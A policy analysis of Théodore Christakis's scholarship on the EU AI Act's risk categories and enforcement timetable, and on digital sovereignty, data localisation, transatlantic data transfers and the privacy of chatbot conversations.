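Christakis replies to the campaigners with the MAPFRE team's point about wording. A ban worded loosely enough to cover passport gates could also cover stadium fans who chose to enrol and could have used a ticket instead. This is a good objection to a loosely worded ban, but it doesn't address EDRi's demand, which concerns mass surveillance. A legislator could ban the scanning of people who have not agreed to it without affecting the enrolled fans.

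### A pyramid for chatbots

By the end of the negotiations, chatbots like ChatGPT rivalled facial recognition as the most disputed subject. The Commission's four risk levels sorted AI by purpose. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had no obvious place among them because people can use a chatbot for purposes as different as writing a poem and helping to reject a job applicant.

In March 2024 Christakis and Karathanasis, in *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, asked whether the pyramid that the Commission used to illustrate the Act's risk levels was still valid. They thought its height had always stood for the seriousness of the risk and its width for the number of applications, so the broad base reassured companies that most AI would face few new rules or none.

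Some proposals would have classed all general-purpose AI as high-risk. Opponents replied that most everyday uses were not high-risk. The December 2023 compromise created a separate category, "systemic risk", for the most powerful models. The law presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Other general-purpose models got lighter duties on documentation, copyright and training data.

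Christakis and Karathanasis concluded that this had saved the risk-based design, though it saved only part of it. Heavier duties still follow greater risk, but the original draft judged risk by a system's purpose, while the new category depends on the model itself, regardless of how people later use it. Kutterer, their colleague at the chair, had already asked in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (January 2024) whether the new rules departed from the original approach.

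More surprisingly, they drew systemic risk *below* high risk. They gave two reasons:

- Systemic harm is uncertain. It may never happen, and the duties on developers may prevent it. A high-risk system, by contrast, has a defined purpose that the law already treats as dangerous.
- The duties are lighter. A provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but needs no such assessment before release.

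A lower layer of a pyramid should be wider than those above it, but in early 2024 probably only two models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, exceeded the threshold. Christakis and Karathanasis therefore drew this layer unusually thin and said its size would change with technology and the threshold.

Some at the chair disagreed and wanted systemic risk placed above high risk, in a more alarming colour, because failures could cascade through society. Christakis and Karathanasis accepted that this would make sense in other classification systems, but thought it would not in the AI Act's.

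Their first reason is the weaker one. Uncertainty about whether a harm will happen has little bearing on how severe it would be, and the Act's own examples include help with biological weapons and loss of human control. High-risk status has also become conditional. According to the same paper, a provider can avoid it by showing that a listed system poses no significant risk, and Christakis and Karathanasis expected many to try.

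A pyramid presents the Act's risk categories as a single scale, so it cannot easily show a product that falls on two levels. Christakis and Karathanasis acknowledge that a recruitment tool built on a powerful model can be high-risk while the model underneath it poses systemic risk. Legal scholars, including Martin Ebers, have also criticised the categories as partly arbitrary.

### The ranking against the timetable

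The number of systemic-risk models has grown since 2024. *High-impact / systemic risk (AI Regulation)*, an unsigned compliance guide, put it at about 25 in April 2026, and Tech Jacks Solutions reported more than 30 in May. Neither is a strong source, and the guide's examples are mostly older models, but both counts are more than ten times the 2024 figure.

The law has moved too. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* set out the new dates. The Act's main stages are now:

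- **1 August 2024:** the Act enters into force.
- **2 February 2025:** the first bans apply, including the one on live police identification.
- **2 August 2025:** duties begin for general-purpose models. Member states should have named their supervisory authorities.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models.
- **2 December 2026:** new bans apply, aimed at "nudification" apps. Older systems must comply with the rules on marking synthetic content.
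- **2 December 2027:** duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometrics.
- **2 August 2028:** duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. McConvey (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement reshapes Europe’s technology strategy*, singled out oversight of the most powerful systems as one of the changes. Christakis and Karathanasis placed general-purpose models in a layer below high-risk systems, but for now only the lower layer has duties in force and an enforcer. They are still right that, on paper, high-risk systems face the stricter checks before sale.

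The delay also affects Christakis and Becuywe's 2021 reading of the facial recognition rules. They expected police who used an exception to be limited to certified software. The exceptions have been available since February 2025, but the certification duties will not start until December 2027, so a country can introduce live scanning in the meantime without meeting them.

Karathanasis (2025) has since argued, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, that the definition of systemic risk is ambiguous because it relies on overlapping terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". The code of practice for general-purpose models lists types of risk, such as cyber offences and loss of control, to reduce this ambiguity. Karathanasis worries that developers could exploit the ambiguity that remains by arguing that a serious risk is not "systemic" or does not fit the list.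 The worry is reasonable, though it is not evidence that developers have done this.

Some organisations must assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Karathanasis explains in *The FRIA in EU AI Act* that this assessment is broader than the one under the GDPR because it covers interference with rights even where no personal data is involved, for example when surveillance discourages people from gathering. But many organisations lack the expertise to do the assessment, and there is no agreed method for measuring the effects.

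Industry pressed to abolish the assessment, but the Omnibus only postponed it, to December 2027. Article 5 already requires police to complete a rights assessment before using live facial recognition, even though Article 27, which sets out what the assessment must contain, does not apply until then.

Enforcement also depends on national authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study by the chair, found that most states were behind schedule in naming them a week before the August 2025 deadline. France planned to share the work among seventeen existing bodies. *EU AI Act Implementation*, a January 2026 note on the chair's website signed "S.P.", counts fifteen uses of AI for the CNIL to oversee, fourteen for the consumer protection directorate and seven for the broadcasting regulator, many of them shared.

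The government then removed the designations from the bill that would have made them official. When the note appeared, France had still not designated any authority, although the ban on live police identification had applied there for more than eleven months. The CNIL could enforce data protection law against a police force that broke the ban, but no French body yet had the job of enforcing the ban itself.

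## Digital sovereignty, data localisation and transatlantic transfers

The AI Act lets Europe set conditions for systems that mostly come from elsewhere. Whether that counts as "digital sovereignty" depends on how the term is defined. Christakis (2020), in *'European Digital Sovereignty'*, argued that it made little sense as a legal concept because "sovereignty" was already one of the most ambiguous words in legal theory. It was extremely powerful in politics, however, because people who wanted quite different things could all ask for it. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, describes digital sovereignty as a once niche idea that leaders such as Ursula von der Leyen and Mario Draghi now promote.

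### Power to regulate and freedom to act

Christakis uses "digital sovereignty" partly to mean the power to regulate. He rejected the complaint that Europe was powerless against large technology companies, citing the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the way EU rules spread. A company that has to follow EU rules to sell in Europe often finds it simpler to follow them everywhere. On this view, the EU was already the world's most powerful digital regulator.

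Christakis also saw limits to European digital sovereignty. Member states disagree among themselves, and EU law exempts national security. Overregulating AI could hold back innovation. Other countries may retaliate, and when two legal systems give a company contradictory orders, Europe can't resolve the conflict alone. He therefore wanted partnerships with like-minded countries. IE University's *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* similarly argues that the EU must go beyond "passive regulatory influence" and build alliances in both the Global North and South.

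A more awkward problem is that the Brussels effect changes how foreign companies behave without producing any European ones. According to SKEMA Publika (2026), the think tank of a French business school, three American firms hold two thirds of the European cloud market. A rule about how those firms handle data can fully achieve its aim without reducing their market share.

That dependence falls under the other meaning of digital sovereignty, strategic autonomy. Christakis thought the worries behind the push for autonomy were legitimate. The "tech war" between the United States and China and the Covid-19 pandemic had both made Europe's dependencies look more serious, and governments had real security concerns about 5G equipment. He feared they would use such concerns to justify ordinary protectionism. He also asked how Europe could copy Chinese policies after years of criticising China's protectionism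 and its closed, heavily monitored internet.

The study concludes that there are hard choices to make and that governments should work out the costs first, but it does not argue that Europe should give up on autonomy. This advice is sensible but leaves open how much a government should pay to become less dependent.

### Keeping data in Europe

Data localisation worried Christakis more than any other policy. A state can localise data openly, by requiring companies to store or process it within its territory, or in effect, by making it so difficult to export that companies keep it there.

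Supporters of data localisation want to protect privacy and stop foreign governments from reading personal and industrial data. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said in August 2020 that he wanted Europeans' data stored and processed in Europe. He said the Chinese and the Russians were doing it and "we will do it too". Christakis accepted that many of these concerns were genuine, but noted that governments can also use data protection to favour domestic businesses. He also worried about the example Europe would set, since Russia had promoted such measures early on and campaign groups considered their spread alarming for the open internet.

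Christakis argued that a restriction should be proportionate to the risk, taking into account the type of data, how likely a foreign government is to obtain it, and whether a less disruptive protection would be enough. Localisation is disproportionate if foreign access is very unlikely and better solutions exist. It could still be justified for some data, so his argument is against a general localisation requirement.

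Localisation can also make data less secure. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Amazon helped Ukraine move large amounts of government, tax, banking and property data to the cloud because Russian attacks could have destroyed data kept only on servers inside Ukraine. Keeping all of it there would have been a poor way to protect Ukrainian sovereignty.

### Schrems II and the demand for unreadable data

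The GDPR restricts exports of personal data. The simplest legal basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Without one, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses, which are model terms binding the foreign recipient. These clauses can't bind the recipient's government, which was the problem in *Schrems II*.

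On 16 July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision that more than 5,300 companies had used to transfer personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law did not offer equivalent protection. The Court upheld the standard contractual clauses but required exporters to examine the recipient country's law and, if it fell short, add "supplementary measures", which the judgment did not list.

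The EDPB issued its draft answer that November. In *Schrems III?*, a three-part article on the European Law Blog, Christakis (2020) wrote that he thought very few countries could meet the Board's standards for foreign surveillance laws. Even in Europe, the European Court of Human Rights had found violations in almost all the surveillance laws it had examined since 2001, and in October 2020 the EU's own court had found fault with French, Belgian and British rules. He also accused the Board of choosing the strictest passages from the case law and leaving out those that gave governments more latitude.

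In its examples, the Board accepted almost no transfers to countries that failed unless the recipient couldn't read the data. Encryption was enough if the recipient had no access to the key. As Christakis pointed out in the second part, this rules out most of the reasons for sending data. A foreign cloud provider, for example, can't run a company's payroll without reading the data. Staff at the American branch of a European company might not even be able to check a European colleague's calendar to arrange a call.

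The Board also told exporters not to rely on "subjective" factors such as the likelihood that authorities would access the data. Christakis found this odd, because much of the GDPR relies on risk assessment. Bird & Bird also found the draft severe, and its *EDPB Publishes draft recommendations on data transfer post Schrems II* said that anyone hoping for leniency would be disappointed.

In the third part, Christakis set out three possible outcomes. Companies could carry on much as before and hope nobody checked. They could keep data in Europe, and he thought the guidance was "inevitably leading" to such localisation, although the Board never used the word. Or other countries could change their surveillance laws. Meanwhile, he wanted the Board to require encryption for high-risk transfers and accept contracts and internal safeguards for the rest.

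All three things happened to some extent. The United States reformed its surveillance rules in 2022. By 2024, Christakis was writing that companies were spending billions to localise data in Europe and that a culture of non-compliance had developed around data transfers.

### The argument against "zero risk"

The Board softened its position slightly in June 2021, when its final guidance allowed exporters to consider how foreign authorities treated such data in practice. National data protection authorities were less flexible. The campaign group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, filed 101 complaints about transfers to the United States, many over Google Analytics, which tracks website visitors. Data protection authorities in ten countries had upheld twelve of the Google Analytics complaints by the time Christakis (2024) attacked the whole approach in *The "Zero Risk" Fallacy*. Google said that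 in fifteen years it had never received the kind of US government demand for this data that the regulators feared.

Christakis argues that nobody can meet a zero-risk standard, and he distinguishes two ways a government can get data. In direct access, an intelligence agency intercepts or hacks data without asking the company. A provider's nationality offers no defence against this, so the customer needs whichever provider has the best security. In compelled access, the government orders the company to hand data over. European companies may also face such orders, because American courts can claim jurisdiction over a foreign company that has only "minimum contacts" with the United States. The providers most likely to avoid these orders are small ones with no international business, which are unlikely to offer the same security or range of services as larger ones.

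He also thinks the GDPR doesn't require zero risk, because it requires organisations to choose safeguards according to risk, and EU law requires restrictions to be proportionate. The Austrian authority had concluded that risk isn't a factor in transfers, because the GDPR explicitly makes it one in other provisions but not in the chapter on transfers. Both readings are reasonable, and only the Court of Justice can decide between them.

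Christakis's practical examples are harder to dismiss. In 2022 a German care-home operator awarded a contract to the European subsidiary of Amazon Web Services, which would have used only servers in the EU. A procurement tribunal cancelled the award, ruling that the mere possibility of access from the United States amounted to a transfer. The state's data protection authority called the ruling legally doubtful, and an appeal court overturned it within two months.

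Christakis also notes that keeping European data in Europe can put a provider in a worse legal position than sending it to the United States. If the provider transfers the data under an adequacy decision and American police then obtain it with a warrant, the provider has complied with the GDPR. But if it keeps the data in Europe and obeys the same warrant, it may breach Article 48, which generally requires an international agreement before a company can act on a foreign order.

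A record of no requests is weak evidence about the likelihood of interception, though. Google can count the orders it receives, but by Christakis's own account direct access nearly always happens without the company's knowledge. In 2020 he had conceded that companies might struggle to assess the likelihood of access by agencies that work in secret.

Christakis thanks two interested parties, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) and the Cross-Border Data Forum, for supporting the study, but describes it as independent and its views as his own. In 2020 he had described CIPL as a think tank with 85 member companies and quoted its paper as one of the best statements of the risk-based approach. These ties are a reason for some caution about the costs, where the study relies on estimates that suit companies that export data, but they do not make its account of American jurisdiction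 wrong.

### Immunity from foreign law

Some governments went further than the data protection authorities and asked for cloud providers that foreign law couldn't reach. France's SecNumCloud label, which the national cybersecurity agency grants to cloud services, has included such a requirement since March 2022. The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main place of business in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of it, and all non-EU shareholders together at most 39%. French public bodies must use a service with this label, or an equivalent one, for particularly sensitive data.

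France wanted the same idea in the EU's planned certification scheme for cloud services, the EUCS. A draft leaked in August 2023 would have applied four conditions at the highest level:

- The provider stores and processes all data in the EU.
- Its headquarters are in the EU.
- No company based outside the EU controls it, even through a veto.
- Staff with access to the data are in the EU, or work under a vetted supervisor who is.

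Certification would have been voluntary, but buyers could have required it in contracts, and other EU laws might have made it compulsory. Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden resisted.

Christakis argued that whether the United States can compel a company depends on whether American courts claim jurisdiction over it and can punish it for refusing, not on whether it meets these conditions. A French-owned provider with a sales office in New York could meet every condition and still receive an order. He asked EU institutions to study the effects on innovation, security, prices and trade obligations before adopting such rules. He cited an estimate by the think tank ECIPE that the rules could cost the EU up to €610 billion a year in lost output, in a worst case where they cover critical sectors broadly.

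France has also had to make exceptions. In a decision published in January 2024, the CNIL allowed Microsoft to host a national warehouse of health data, because no provider subject only to European law could meet the project's technical needs. French cloud companies disputed that and started a petition. Christakis thought the CNIL had in effect accepted a balancing of risks.

### What the sovereignty camp gets right

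Ownership rules may reduce the risk, even though they don't give immunity from American law. An American parent company is always within reach of American courts, whereas a European provider with a small US business may be able to contest jurisdiction, or close that business and keep its European customers. If risk is a matter of degree, as Christakis says, a risk-based approach ought to count any reduction in the rules' favour.

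In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. He added that this had not happened. Christakis would presumably stress the absence of any such case, while supporters of zero risk will remember that Carniaux could give no guarantee.

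The 2024 study contains much less about losing a service altogether. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. In 2026 Anthropic blocked foreign nationals' access to two of its latest AI models. Neither encryption nor a low number of past data requests helps a customer whose supplier has cut it off. Christakis's own test might well justify European hosting for a tax office or a hospital network, where even an unlikely interruption would do enormous harm.

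AI has given this argument more force in France. A speaker at a 2026 hearing in the Assemblée nationale said that older systems processed data while AI helps with medical, legal and strategic decisions, so a country that depends on foreign AI depends on others for reasoning as well as storage. At another hearing of the Assemblée nationale inquiry, a speaker said the state had made progress with sovereign storage but operators of vital infrastructure still relied heavily on American clouds. The speaker suggested that cybersecurity was perhaps crowding out sovereignty as a criterion. Those operators seem to be making the choice that Christakis recommends, which protects them well against hackers but does not reduce their dependence. The same speaker cited an estimate by Cigref, an association of large French organisations that use digital technology, that about €264 billion was flowing out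 each year.

### The position in 2026

Transfers to the United States are lawful again, at least to American companies that sign up to the new rules. According to ICLE's *Schrems III* (2023), President Biden signed an executive order with new data protection commitments in October 2022, and the Commission adopted an adequacy decision, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Christakis had said in 2020 that binding changes might satisfy EU standards without a new act of Congress, and the Commission agreed, although a later president can revoke an executive order.

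Philippe Latombe, a French MP, immediately challenged the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Christakis thought the case might be inadmissible. The EU's General Court dismissed it on the merits in September 2025, and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both previous arrangements. If the Court strikes down this one too, companies will have to rely on standard contractual clauses again, and the argument over risk will resume.

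Latombe has also pressed the French government about its own cloud policy. In his parliamentary question *Application de la doctrine Cloud au centre de l'État*, he noted that the engineering school Polytechnique had suspended its contract with Microsoft, and said Europeans were gradually realising that they needed to protect their data from American law. He chaired the Assemblée nationale's inquiry into digital dependence, which delivered its report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026), on 8 July 2026.

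The EU certification scheme has moved in Christakis's direction. In the parliamentary question *Recul en matière de souveraineté numérique*, National Rally MP Sabatou says the Commission is giving up on requiring immunity from foreign law even at the highest level, and calls this a major retreat. For public purchasing, the EU has produced a separate Cloud Sovereignty Framework that scores services in several categories. In *Risque pour la souveraineté française concernant le cloud européen*, Lachaud, an MP at the other end of the chamber, passed on cloud companies' concerns about how the scoring treats legal immunity. Scoring at least fits the idea that sovereignty comes in degrees, though a service might offset weak legal protection with high scores in other categories.

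Christakis still supports proportionality. In June 2026 he wrote for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, about European policymakers' reaction to Anthropic's decision, so his work now covers access to technology as well as access to data. His thinking has developed most clearly, however, on chatbots.

### Who can read a chatbot conversation

In March 2026 Christakis published the first part of a study of what happens to people's conversations with chatbots. As Cross-Border Data Forum's *New Study* explains, it compared how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek handle them, including for training, human review and advertising. The second part, Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, looks at who else can get them. People confide in chatbots as they might in a doctor or a lawyer, but in law the conversation is an ordinary record. It can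 leave the provider in four ways:

- The provider reports it to the police. Automated classifiers flag alarming conversations and staff review some of them, but the public knows almost nothing about the criteria or the error rates. One case ended with an armed police call-out in Strasbourg.
- The state demands it. A request to preserve data can defeat the user's "delete" button. Christakis also expects "reverse-prompt" warrants, which would ask a provider to identify everyone who typed a particular prompt.
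- An opponent in a lawsuit obtains it. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case, nearly all from people with no part in the dispute. Within three months the demand had passed 100 million.
- Someone steals or leaks it.

The law is unsettled. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that chats should count as "electronic communications" under American law, as exchanges with websites have for more than twenty years. Courts have disagreed about whether to protect the exchanges of people who use AI to prepare their own cases. In *Heppner*, a federal judge in New York refused to protect a defendant's exchanges with a chatbot. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court treated such exchanges as protected litigation preparation and refused to order their disclosure, according to Dechert, a law firm. In June, Christakis discussed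 whether users need an "AI privilege" in ICLE's webinar *‘AI Privilege’*.

Moving the servers to Europe would not solve much of this. A European provider can also suffer a breach or report a user to the police, and Christakis notes that European court procedure can be used to obtain chats in a divorce or an employment dispute. He puts more faith in what he calls "Sealed Mode", a system designed so that the provider can't read or reuse the conversation.

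Meta announced something close to this for WhatsApp on 13 May 2026. Christakis and Swire (2026) explain how it works in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*. The user's phone first checks that Meta's server is running the published code, then encrypts the message with a key that only a sealed area of the server's hardware can use. Inside that area, the AI model reads the message and writes a reply. The system encrypts the reply, sends it back and erases the conversation when the user leaves. Meta's staff and its other systems have access only to encrypted data.

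The protection depends on the chips, the code and an independent relay that hides the user's identity. One audit found 28 problems, eight of them serious, and Meta fixed those eight before launch. Christakis and Swire did not test the system themselves. According to Christakis's study, the launch "vindicates" Sealed Mode. That is a little generous, since he and Swire acknowledge that Meta had announced the underlying technology almost a year before he proposed the idea. The design also prevents the provider from stepping in when a user is planning violence, because the provider can't see the conversation.

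In 2020 Christakis objected to the EDPB's demand for unreadable data because a company couldn't process what it couldn't read. Sealed hardware weakens that objection and makes the Board's demand look easier to meet for some uses, because a company can now process data that its own staff cannot see. His support for the hardware is consistent with his earlier position, which always reserved technical protection for high-risk data, and these records are among the most sensitive. The chips come from AMD and Nvidia, both American companies, so Europe would still depend on American suppliers even if they couldn't read the data.
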